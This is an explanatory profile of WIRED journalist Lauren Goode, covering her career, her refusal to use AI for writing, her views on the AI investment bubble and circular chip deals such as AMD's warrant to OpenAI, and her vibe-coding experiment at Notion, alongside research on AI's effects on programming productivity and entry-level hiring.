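# Lauren Goode on Silicon Valley culture, AI hype and corporate conduct

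## Who is Lauren Goode, and how does she cover AI?

Lauren Goode is a journalist who writes about Silicon Valley for WIRED, an American technology magazine and website. She spent the first part of her career testing phones, watches and apps. She now covers the industry behind them, and since ChatGPT's release she has written mostly about who funds artificial intelligence, who works on it and how those people behave. *Lauren Goode*, HumanX's speaker page for an April 2026 technology conference, lists her as a senior correspondent covering AI, venture capital, startups and workplace culture.

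Generative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) come up throughout her work. Generative AI, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is software that produces text, images or code after training on large amounts of human-made data. It learns its rules from that data rather than from a programmer, which also makes its inner workings hard to see, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* points out. AGI means a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed test for it, so two people who disagree about how close it is may only disagree about the definition.

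A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023) describes an example from early that year. Gideon Lichfield, then WIRED's global editorial director, asked ChatGPT which American cities a reporter should visit to see the effects of predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. It gave him a plausible list with plausible reasons. He then asked when each city had started using it and what the sources were. ChatGPT returned web addresses at local news outlets, all of them dead. Sarah Scire, the Nieman Lab reporter, asked the same questions and also got dead links to real newspapers, including the *Baltimore Sun* and the *Washington Post*. Her best guess was that ChatGPT, which could not look up live articles at the time, had imitated the format of a *Baltimore Sun* link. This kind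 of error is awkward for journalists because the invented addresses looked exactly like real ones until somebody clicked. The version of OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's search engine Bing gave her working links.

### From gadgets to the business of AI

Goode studied English at Clark University in Massachusetts, earned a master's degree at Stanford and began her career in cable television. According to Talking Biz News (2018), she was then a multimedia producer and reporter at The Wall Street Journal's digital network from 2008 to 2011, where she helped launch live video and co-hosted a technology show called "Digits". She then reviewed products for AllThingsD, and later ran consumer technology coverage at Recode as managing editor.

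Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher founded both of those sites. Mossberg did much to establish the consumer technology review, and Swisher was among the best-known reporters in Silicon Valley. "They took me under their wing," Goode says in Clark University's *Lauren Goode ’03 stays wired to the tech world*, a profile from about 2018. She and Swisher also co-hosted the podcast "Too Embarrassed to Ask", according to the Computer History Museum's speaker page, *Lauren Goode*.

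Goode then spent three years at The Verge as a senior technology editor, where she made a video series, "Next Level", that won a regional Emmy. In 2017 Apple released a watch with its own mobile connection, LTE, so that the owner could leave the phone at home. Goode wore one and wrote that it "failed at the LTE part", because it had trouble switching from Wi-Fi to the mobile network. Apple issued a statement warning early customers about the problem, and according to Clark University, a software fix came out two weeks after her review. She later brought the same method to AI, using a product for a while and recording where it fell short of the company's promise.

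WIRED hired Goode as a senior gear writer in the spring of 2018. Worth's *Lauren Goode*, an older biography, still lists her beat as "products, apps, services, and consumer tech issues". She co-hosted Gadget Lab, WIRED's flagship podcast at the time, and later hosted another podcast, Get Wired. Roush mentions Get Wired when introducing an interview with her in *Wired’s Goode*.

Her recorded opinions from that period are about phones and social networks. They are dated, but they help in understanding her later work. She spoke to her old university during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it emerged that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. She was enthusiastic about what she called "the democratization of technology", which let a filmmaker use a phone instead of the expensive equipment needed a decade earlier. She also thought the industry was "just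 starting to enter this kind of self-correction phase", with people looking harder at what their use of these tools meant. She said somebody might dethrone Facebook, but that the company had been "uncannily good" at buying its rivals or copying their features. Her pleasure in tools that let amateurs do an expert's job and her wariness about the companies selling them both turn up again in her writing on AI.

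By 2025 she had moved to WIRED's business desk, and the range of the new job is easy to see from a single month. Between September 29 and October 27 of that year Goode (2025) shared six stories of her own on the social network Bluesky. They covered:

- the end of Sunshine, a startup founded by the former Yahoo chief Marissa Mayer
- a chip deal between OpenAI and AMD
- OpenAI's plan to run other companies' apps inside ChatGPT
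- Intel's new chip factory in Arizona, which she toured in a clean-room suit
- the disappearance of blog posts about AI from the website of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency
- AI and religion.

There is no product review among them.

### How to read the different kinds of article

Four of those six stories have a co-author, and one of the other two is an essay. The kind of article matters for judging what Goode thinks, because some kinds contain much more of her own opinion than others.

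She is most present in her first-person features. For one that WIRED published on August 21, 2025, Goode (2025) spent two days at the software company Notion learning to vibe-code, which means making software by telling an AI in ordinary language what the code should do. She states her opinions in the first person and separates what she believes from what she hopes. After agreeing with Notion's engineers that people will still have a place in this kind of work, she adds, "I want it to be true, anyway."

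Goode is open about the limits of this kind of reporting. Notion chose to let her in, and in return for access she agreed to identify rank-and-file engineers only by their first names. Experienced staff sat beside her while she worked. She calls the experiment "solipsistically insightful", which seems about right. It is good evidence of how these tools feel to a beginner with expert help, but much weaker evidence of what they do for a company over a year.

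It also shows why headlines are a poor guide to her views, since at most publications they are at least as much the editors' work as the writer's. The headline on the Notion feature, which Longreads (2025) repeated when it recommended the piece the next day, ended with the question "Why Did I Love It?" She did enjoy herself, but she also writes that the experience left her with no longing to learn programming, and the feature is much more mixed than "love" suggests.

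Goode's essays also show her own position. *AI Is Not God*, from October 2025, was part of a WIRED package of 17 pieces on how AI is changing people, and Goode thanked her editors on Bluesky for asking the staff for "our takes on AI". A take is an opinion, so it is fair to treat the essay's argument as her own view, which would be unfair with a news report.

Most of the opinions in an executive interview belong to the guest, and readers need to notice the short phrases that attribute them. In *Queen of Chips*, Goode (2025) introduces Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, for WIRED's issue of November and December 2025. Goode writes that the United States is in an AI race with China, "to hear her and everyone else in semiconductors talk", which attributes the claim to the chip industry without endorsing it. She also uses "she says" to attribute to Su the claim that AMD's new chips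 beat Nvidia's. But she credits Su with a "remarkable 10-year turnaround" at AMD without attributing that judgment to anyone else, so the praise is her own.

Her questions need to be read with the same care, because an interviewer who asks an executive whether the AI boom is a bubble may believe that it is, or may just want to see how the executive handles the question.

Goode's news stories show the least of her own views. On October 6, 2025, she and her colleague Will Knight reported the AMD deal in *OpenAI's Blockbuster AMD Deal Is a Bet on Near-Limitless Demand for AI*. The summary under that headline attributes the belief in growing demand to OpenAI and the warnings of a bubble to "skeptics", and neither reporter takes a side. When a co-written story like this does include a judgment, readers can't tell which reporter made it.

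Her Bluesky posts about her own stories are looser than the stories. WIRED's headline that same day was that OpenAI *wants* ChatGPT to be an operating system, the basic software on which other programs run. In her post, she wrote that ChatGPT "is starting to look" like one, presenting OpenAI's ambition as her own observation. Another headline mentioned Intel's "Hail Mary," which she called a "desperate Hail Mary" when she posted the link. These changes are small, but they give a fair idea of what she would say in her stories if the format let her. She also reposts many other people's posts, which can't be read the same way.

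In December 2025 Goode was co-hosting WIRED's podcast Uncanny Valley with Michael Calore. The hosts had changed by 2026, so an episode's date matters. Wired's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Isn’t Afraid of the Competition* (2025), the December 11 episode, shows how easily a guest's views can be mistaken for a host's. In it, the two hosts discuss an onstage interview Goode had done with Su the week before. The title describes Su's state of mind, and the notes link to an article whose headline, that worries about an AI bubble are overblown, is also Su's opinion. Someone skimming the page could think Goode had said it. Her own views are in the hosts' conversation, where listeners have to notice who is speaking and whether she is summarizing a guest or giving her own opinion.

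### Her rule on using AI herself

Goode does not use AI to write. Over lunch at Notion, an engineer asked whether she ever had ChatGPT write her articles, a question she had already heard more than once that summer. "Never," she answered, and the engineer's eyes widened. Goode said this was "a matter of principle", not a judgment on whether an AI can "cobble together passable writing". She also told Lisa Su that she does not use AI for writing.

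Her employer, WIRED, has its own rule, for partly different reasons. When Lichfield published the magazine's policy on generative AI in early 2023, Scire had not seen a similar one from any other news outlet. The policy bars text written or edited by AI, even a few sentences of boilerplate explaining quantum computing. WIRED treats undisclosed use of such text as "tantamount to plagiarism". The policy also bars AI images, partly because of the lawsuits around them and partly because many photographers make their living from the stock pictures that AI images would replace. Staff may ask an AI to suggest headlines, social media posts or story ideas, but an editor must approve the final headline or post for accuracy. Nieman Lab reports that some of the story ideas in early tests were false leads or boring.

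Several of Lichfield's reasons were about the quality of the tools, which made mistakes, were biased and wrote dull prose. These reasons weaken as the models get better, and he knew it, since WIRED wrote in the policy that it may change its mind. Goode's reason does not weaken in the same way, because if she refuses on principle, a model that wrote well would make no difference. She does not say in the feature what the principle is. The nearest thing in WIRED's policy is Lichfield's remark that people who write for a living should constantly be thinking about how to put complex ideas in their own words, which would still apply however much the software improved.

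Goode's rule is narrower than "never" implies. During the same two days in which she said it, she had Claude write code for Notion's app, some of which went out to users, and she drew on Claude's notes to draft one of her requests. So she is willing to let an AI do work that in some sense carries her name, and to use AI tools heavily in order to report on them, but she writes the prose for her readers herself.

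Goode decided not to mention to the engineer that changes to search engines, and the AI summaries that now appear above the results, "have tanked the web traffic going to news sites", or that almost everyone she knows is worried about their job. She believes the industry she covers is damaging her own, which gives her a stake in the answer whenever she asks a founder what AI will do to other people's work. This does not make her reporting wrong, and she states her belief in print, where readers can allow for it.

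## Does she think AI is overhyped?

Goode thinks AI is partly overhyped, but she distrusts the people selling it more than AI itself. She said this most clearly in her 2025 WIRED interview with AMD's Lisa Su, after Su told her that she seemed pretty skeptical about AI. Goode retold the exchange that autumn in *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*, an episode of WIRED's Uncanny Valley. She said she had answered that the people most positive about AI right now are "those who stand to benefit the most", and had then quoted the novelist William Gibson's line about the future being here but not evenly distributed. She told listeners that she thinks this is where we are headed.

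Goode gives two opinions of her own in that answer. The first is that the loudest optimism about AI comes from people with money in it. The second is about fairness and doesn't depend on whether AI is overhyped, since AI could do everything its makers promise and still leave most of the gains with a few people.

Goode and Su did agree about medicine. Both had had a parent in intensive care and came away thinking that AI could help there. PC Gamer's *When CEO Lisa Su is finished making AMD the default choice* featured this part of the interview in its headline, in which Su hopes to use AI to help fix the "travesty" of modern health care. Goode also worried that biased systems could end up denying people care.

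Goode says she and Su "sort of diverged" on topics beyond medicine. She asked Su about scaling, which means making models better by making them bigger, and about the balance between training models and running them for users, known as inference. She also asked about content moderation and what happens to a society where people can't tell real from fake.

Su's defense was that people should judge AI by how fast it improves. That standard makes sense for an investor or an engineer, because a tool that makes many mistakes this year may make few the next. It is a weaker answer to Goode's worries. A better system next year doesn't help a patient whom a biased system turns away today, and faster improvement doesn't by itself spread the benefits more evenly.

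### Does it matter who is doing the hyping?

Su sells the chips that AI models run on, so she has an interest in the optimistic view. That is a good reason to check what she says, but it doesn't show that she is wrong. Selling those chips also means she knows more than almost anyone about how many of them customers want. PC Gamer, which has little reason to flatter chip executives, found her "pragmatic" in the interview, with few bullish predictions about overtaking Nvidia, the market leader.

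Goode's observation about who is positive about AI also has exceptions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, fits it well. He denied that AI was a bubble and called the boom a "natural transition" to a new kind of computing, and Goode remarked on the podcast that it made sense he would think so. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stands to benefit from AI as much as almost anyone, and he had raised the possibility of an AI bubble that summer, as Goode's co-host, Michael Calore, recalled at the start of the same episode.

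Skeptics have interests as well. The guest that day, WIRED contributor Brian Merchant, had written a book defending the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, and joked that he was their "Rehabilitator in Chief". Goode believes AI is damaging her own trade. If having a stake disqualified a speaker, it would have disqualified everyone on the episode. Her argument is best taken as a way for a reporter to decide whose claims to check first, and the claims still have to be checked.

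Goode also asked Su about AI destroying humanity, but asking doesn't show how likely Goode thinks that is. When she listed the interview's topics on the podcast, she left out extinction. The closest she came in that episode was "We're cooked", a joke about OpenAI's business plan. The dangers she raises in her own voice are more immediate, such as convincing fakes and unequal gains. She has not taken a side between people who fear a catastrophe and people who dismiss it, and her skepticism about the marketing doesn't imply one.

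### The four-part bubble test

A person can think AI is useful and still think investors are overpaying for it. Merchant defined an AI bubble for Goode and Calore as more money going into AI than it will ever return in profit. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) makes the same distinction about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The essay treats it as settled that LLMs have value, but leaves open whether they have enough to justify an industry that needs trillions of dollars.

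Merchant had tried to get past what he called "vibes-based commentary" by using a test from two scholars, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch. Their 2019 book, *Bubbles and Crashes*, collects as many historical technology booms as they could find and asks why some turned into bubbles when others didn't. They settled on four factors:

- Uncertainty about how the technology will make money. Everyone could see that electric light was important, but it took decades to work out whether the business lay in bulbs for the home or in giant lighting towers for cities. Merchant's example from AI is Altman, who said in OpenAI's early days that the plan was to build AGI and ask it how to make a profit.
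- Pure plays, meaning companies whose fate depends almost entirely on one technology. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is one.
- Novice investors who can easily buy in. Anybody with the trading app Robinhood can own a piece of Nvidia.
- A shared belief among investors that this technology is the future, usually after a spectacular demonstration. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic did it for aviation in the 1920s. Merchant thinks ChatGPT's sudden popularity did it for AI.

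Goldfarb and Kirsch score a technology from 0 to 8. For AI, Goode told listeners, they came back with "a big fat 8".

Merchant went further and concluded that this "could be a bubble to end all bubbles". He said on the episode that the scholars probably wouldn't go so far, because their test counts the ingredients of a bubble and doesn't measure how much damage a crash would do. His own definition implies a more basic limit, because nobody can know what AI will return until much later. An 8 therefore means that AI looks a lot like earlier bubbles did before they burst. That is a serious warning, but it is based on resemblance and gives no date for a crash.

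### What Goode added

Goode mostly asked questions in the episode, but three of them came with a view attached.

She doubted that "pure play" fits AI. She said Nvidia might count, although she guessed that Huang would object even to that. But she said AI models have many parts, and companies could make money from them in many ways. Merchant answered that Nvidia used to be known for gamers' graphics cards and has since reorganized itself around AI chips. His argument about Nvidia is stronger, because "pure play" describes how much a company depends on a technology, and a company can depend entirely on one that has many uses.

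Her doubt is more convincing for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which had enormous businesses before ChatGPT and account for much of the spending on AI. Calore put Big Tech's AI spending for 2025 at $400 billion, with more to follow in 2026. Most of this is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centers and chips. A company that pays for its data centers out of advertising profits can survive if its bet on AI fails. But public investors are getting a purer bet on AI than they had when she spoke. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) covers the IPO plans of Anthropic, which has no older business to fall back on.

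Goode also suggested that "circular, large-scale investments" by the likes of Nvidia, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank were a bigger danger than the novice investors the test looks for. In such deals, AI companies and their suppliers buy from, or take stakes in, one another. Merchant agreed, and added Goldfarb's remark that AI is so uncertain that everyone investing in it is a novice. Nvidia alone was about 8 percent of the stock market at the time, according to Merchant, so people with pensions and index funds were exposed to the big companies' bets even if they had never used Robinhood.

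Finally, Goode wondered whether what lasts about generative AI will be "its influence rather than its real potential for commercialization", though she said she might be far off. Merchant had just pointed out that the fiber-optic cables of the dot-com boom stayed useful after the crash, whereas today's AI chips may not be much use in ten years. Goode suggested that AI might be less like cables and more like radio or social media, something that produces content and replaces some office work. Merchant agreed and called it a tool for making content and reducing wages.

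The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support her contrast, because radio and social media had great influence and also made a great deal of money. By Merchant's account, radio went through a bubble in the 1920s before its business model was clear. If AI follows radio, many early investors could lose their money, and the industry could still become very profitable for those who remain.

Goode summed up her view on the show by saying that an AI crash could hurt the economy more than the dot-com bust did, that AI could fundamentally change how people work and live, and that both could turn out to be true. Her remarks don't amount to saying that AI is a bubble.

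### How a circular deal works

The AMD deal that Goode and Knight had reported a few weeks earlier, in October 2025, is a good example. OpenAI agreed to buy a huge number of AMD chips, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD's shares for almost nothing.

OpenAI (2025) announced that it would install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. The industry uses gigawatts, a measure of electrical power, to describe the size of a data center. Semafor's *OpenAI, AMD sign massive chips deal* (2025) compares the electricity needed for the whole order to what five million American homes use. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue from the deal.

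In return, AMD issued a warrant, a contract that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. The shares vest, or become available, in stages as OpenAI buys more chips and as AMD's stock reaches certain prices. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* gives one of those targets as $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

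That is roughly the size of the chip order, if "tens of billions" is right. So OpenAI could recover a large part of what it pays AMD by selling AMD's own stock, at the expense of AMD's existing shareholders, who would each own a smaller share of the company. The stock's price depends on investors believing in orders like OpenAI's. Semafor reports that AMD's shares soared on the news.

Circular deals are worrying because each company makes the other look stronger while things go well, but trouble at one can hurt both. If OpenAI ran short of money, AMD would lose a giant customer, its stock would probably fall, and OpenAI's warrant would lose value just when it needed the cash. The companies argue that the deal gives both of them a reason to make the chips work. The deal also protects AMD, because OpenAI gets no shares unless it deploys the chips.

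The safeguard affects how the deal should be described. On the podcast, Goode spoke of OpenAI "taking a 10 percent stake in AMD", and Merchant said that OpenAI now owned a chunk of the company. Goode had been more exact on Bluesky the day the deal was announced, writing that it gave OpenAI "the option" to acquire 10 percent. It was still only an option almost a year later, since none of the shares had vested by September 26, 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

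The same article covers AMD's first accounting charge for these warrants, a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The charge also includes a second warrant, which AMD gave to Meta in February 2026 for another 160 million shares at a cent each. At AMD's early November share price of about $484, the two warrants would be worth roughly $155 billion if every share vested, and OpenAI and Meta would together own about 16 percent of AMD.

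Goode was right to single out this kind of deal, at least in that AMD went on to make more of them. James (2026) reports in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that in July 2026 AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of chips and invest up to $5 billion in the company. Dina (2026) reports in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* that in October AMD said it would invest $1 billion in Meta, following $3 billion from Nvidia. In these deals the supplier buys shares in its customer, the reverse of the OpenAI deal. A fall in AI spending would now hurt both AMD's sales and its investments.

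### Su's denial, a year later

In her onstage interview with Goode in San Francisco in December 2025, Su rejected the claim that the technology sector was drifting into an AI bubble, Digitimes reported. By Goode's own rule, Su's denial needed checking because it came two months after a deal whose full payoff depends on AMD's stock rising.

Demand has supported Su's position so far. AMD (2025) reported record revenue of $9.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, quarterly revenue had risen 46 percent to $13.4 billion. AMD also sells processors for ordinary computers and servers, so AI doesn't account for all of that, but the new chips at the center of the OpenAI deal had only just begun to ship. OpenAI was also arranging to get AMD hardware through other companies. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a six-year agreement for TensorWave to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts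 of AMD-powered capacity.

Strong chip sales can't show whether AI is overhyped, though, because chipmakers are paid when customers build data centers, and customers build them in a bubble as well as in a healthy boom. Better evidence is whether the companies using the chips can find enough paying customers of their own.

Anthropic's accounts are useful evidence because the company had to publish them to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year before. This twelvefold increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that generative AI has little commercial potential. On the podcast, Merchant had cited an MIT study in which 95 percent of firms using generative AI for automation had yet to see a return, which may have been a fair picture of 2025. Anthropic's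 sales show that customers are willing to pay a great deal for AI, but not whether they are now making money from it.

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. The operating loss, which is a better guide to whether the business covers its costs, was $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue. Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

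The commitments are much more alarming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the headline total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, which would bring it to more than $1 trillion. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone, without paying its employees.

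Whether that is reckless depends almost entirely on how fast Anthropic's revenue grows. It grew about 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144 percent the quarter before. Even at that slower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, and the commitments would start to look manageable. If revenue leveled off soon, Anthropic could not pay, and its suppliers would be hurt too, including AMD, which would hold Anthropic's shares as well as its orders.

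## What did she learn about AI and work?

Goode learned that someone who can't program can add a small feature to a commercial app in under an hour if programmers are sitting beside her. She came away expecting AI to both destroy and create jobs. Later research mostly fits that view, but it also suggests that large firms that adopt AI coding tools tend to keep their current programmers and hire fewer beginners, a pattern she could hardly have seen in two days at one company.

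She asked her editors for the assignment because she "wanted to survive the future." Notion, a San Francisco company of about 1,000 people, makes an app for notes and to-do lists. Most of the engineers Goode talked to there preferred to code with Anthropic's Claude, so she was also seeing what some of Anthropic's customers pay for.

"Vibe coding" was then a new term, which The Information traces to a February 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla. He described letting the AI work, forgetting "that the code even exists" and pasting error messages back in without comment. Goode uses the term more loosely, as a euphemism for "AI-assisted". Notion's engineers tested and debugged the AI's code before releasing it, so much of what they did was not vibe coding in Karpathy's sense. Goode's own part was closer to it. She realized only in her last hours at Notion that she had never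 asked which programming language she was using (TypeScript).

### Two days at Notion

Her first task, on a Thursday in mid-July 2025, was to fix the way Notion displayed mermaid diagrams, a type of chart. The text in them was often too small to read, and users couldn't enlarge it. An engineer named Quinn opened Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and had Claude look into the problem. The diagrams turned out to be static images with no code to respond to a click.

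Goode then used Claude's notes to write a request for a full-screen view. She also pasted in a message in which the engineering team had suggested turning the diagram into an ordinary image, which users could already enlarge. Claude wrote about 100 lines of code. The diagrams now expanded, but they were still too small, partly transparent and badly spaced. Goode spent half an hour asking for corrections while Quinn and a colleague, Modi, talked her through them.

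The engineers picked the problem and had a good idea of the solution. Claude navigated Notion's enormous code base and wrote the change. Goode worded the requests and looked at the results. When she presented the work to the staff on Friday, a manager asked how long it had taken from start to finish. They counted 30 minutes, plus 15 that Quinn had spent preparing, and somebody said "Wow."

For the second task, she worked with an engineer named Lucy on a one-click way to alphabetize lists made by Notion's AI. They used an agent (an AI that carries out a multi-step job by itself) from a company called Codegen. The agent ran on Claude, so when Claude went down, work on the feature stopped until it came back.

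The third task was to build whatever she liked. Goode wanted users to be able to type "to do reorder pet food" and have Notion add it to a list, without repeating items from other recent lists. Her first version produced endless duplicates because she had got the logic backward. Brian, a product designer, advised her to pretend she was talking to "a smart intern". She reversed the logic and described what she wanted in more detail, and 40 minutes later they had a prototype. It cost $7 in Claude usage, not counting the time of the people in the room, which would have cost much more.

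Goode concluded from this that the AIs "demand that we articulate exactly what we want". She compared it to reporting, where she also gets answers by asking again more precisely.

### Was it faster?

Nobody at Notion did the same tasks without AI, so there is no way to know how much time Claude saved. The manager asked a question and got a number in reply, but the "wow" was only an impression, and programmers' impressions of AI have been badly wrong.

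Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on established software projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude, the combination Goode used for her diagrams a few weeks after the trial's data collection ended.

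Both results can be true, because the programmers in the trial were experts on their own code and Goode was new to Notion's. A senior iPhone developer described something similar in the comments under *Much Ado About Vibe Coding*, a blog post recommending her feature. Claude Code built him a web app in days, when learning to make it himself would have taken months. On an iPhone app, where he had expertise, he ended up finishing the work by hand. This is one person's story, but it plausibly explains why a beginner might be more impressed than an expert.

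The slowdown finding is also out of date. From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, and the margin of error again included no effect. These figures probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the trial missed the work where AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much.

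Even when AI speeds up work, the value of that work may not rise as much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April of that year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR suspects that some of those answers are also too high, and its own staff, who know the earlier trial, gave the lowest ones. At the Friday meeting where Goode presented, one engineer showed an app that kept track of the flavored syrups in the office drinks machine. AI had made such an app quick to build, but it was probably not worth much to Notion.

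### Can code be bad if it runs?

Goode asked Ivan Zhao, Notion's chief executive, whether vibe coding puts more bad software into the world. He replied that code is either correct or incorrect. Someone can write poor sentences, he said, but a poorly written program won't run. Goode objected that AI code sometimes goes wrong. That matters little on a hobby website, but the consequences are greater if the software is for trains.

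She was right, and her own work at Notion had already produced two counterexamples. The first versions of her to-do feature and the diagram fix both ran, but one filled the list with duplicates and the other left the text too small. Software can also work well and still be insecure, or very hard for the next engineer to change. Zhao conceded that younger coders might get a false sense of competence. His remedy was to pair them with senior people, who have "taste", but taste would be useless if code were only ever correct or incorrect.

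Pairing certainly helped Goode, but much AI-written code gets no such attention. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined 2,019 proposed changes to public software projects from developers who used Claude. For 95 percent of the changes, the developer who proposed the change also added it to the project, and for 90 percent, nobody else had approved it. Many developers were working on their own projects, where there may be nobody to ask, so review may well be more common at companies.

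Those habits also weaken Hua's main finding. A US export order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users fell back on a model with lower test scores. Among 297 of them, the share of changes merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance. But more than 90 percent of their changes were merged, mostly by the people who had proposed them, so a better model had little room to raise that share.

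Data from inside companies is more worrying. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes how the firm Faros AI monitored 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. It reports that individual developers were still getting more done in May 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research in which most changes written with Claude Code were accepted, but people had to revise nearly half of those first. Goode's half hour of corrections seems to have been fairly typical.

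### What happens to the jobs?

The engineers Goode met were fairly calm about their future. One compared the panic to the arrival of the compiler, which translates readable code into machine instructions. He said people should imagine every programmer becoming 100 times as productive, rather than one person doing the work of 100 programmers. His manager agreed that "everybody's just doing more". Another engineer thought vibe coding was mostly good for quick prototypes and that huge problems would still need people to plan and work together.

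The compiler engineer's two pictures rest on the same arithmetic. If every programmer does 100 times as much, a company that wants the same amount of software needs only one programmer in 100. His version is reassuring only if demand for software grows about as fast as productivity. Zhao fills any time that AI saves him with more work, which is slight evidence for that version.

Simon Last, a Notion cofounder, was less calm. He told Goode that "at least right now" the company was still hiring engineers very actively, though it wanted ones who were "really bullish on coding tools". Goode remarks that "right now" was "doing a lot of work". Last, who was in a better position to know than almost anyone else she met there, also said it would be crazy not to be a bit scared. Goode realized only after leaving that she had forgotten to ask what he was scared of.

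Last had tried running three coding tools at once and found it as stressful as being a manager. Notion's staff have since delegated more work to such tools. In a promotional customer story from OpenAI, a Notion manager gives OpenAI's coding agent a task, goes into a block of meetings and comes back to a finished feature.

Goode concludes, half-jokingly, that AI will do both: "Is AI going to kill our jobs or create more jobs? Yes." She also hopes, and tends to believe, that people with very specialized skills or knowledge will stay in demand. In *How To Become a Vibe Coder* (2025), a Wired podcast episode released the same day as the feature, she and Michael Calore discussed whether vibe coding means the end of coding as people know it. According to the show's description, vibe coding is already affecting "who gets hired".

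Early evidence supports the answer "yes," though it may sound evasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on freelancers in which demand for writing, translation and other replaceable skills fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. But a translator who loses work can't easily take one of the new programming jobs, so the total number of jobs doesn't show who is worse off.

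Among programmers, AI mostly affects beginners. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 firms that employ 38 percent of US programmers. They used the timing of contract reviews to study the effect of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, because firms that bought it early were already hiring more people than firms that didn't. Large firms tend to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and these firms had fixed their review dates with GitHub before Copilot existed. Firms with early reviews were therefore more likely to get Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

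Firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review cut their technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. The firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before but became pickier, and the new hires had about 1.3 more years of experience. Departures didn't rise.

This is the best evidence available on the question, because the study's design is close to an experiment. It covers only large firms, and people those firms turn away may find work elsewhere. Raymond and Dillon also attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions. But their data ends in June 2025, when Copilot was much more limited than the agents Goode tried a month later.

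The same pattern appears outside programming. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found no widespread job losses. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent in the data for July 2025, the month of Goode's visit. They don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the differences predate ChatGPT.

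In both studies, employers adjusted by hiring less rather than by pushing people out. Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI will therefore miss most of the effect. Job advertisements can also mislead. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15 percent rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, alongside a 20 percent fall in young developers' employment.

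Goode's success at Notion is consistent with this. Raymond and Dillon note that AI gives beginners some of the largest gains on individual tasks. Yet firms that adopt it want fewer beginners. Last and Brian both compared the AI to interns, and if a company can get a smart intern's work from AI for $7, it has less reason to hire a human intern.

It also creates a problem for Zhao's plan to have senior engineers supervise, because senior engineers start out as junior ones. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes how leading South Korean technology companies have stopped recruiting new graduates in annual groups. Entry-level positions made up only 4.4 percent of the country's IT job postings, though AI's role in the hiring decline is uncertain.

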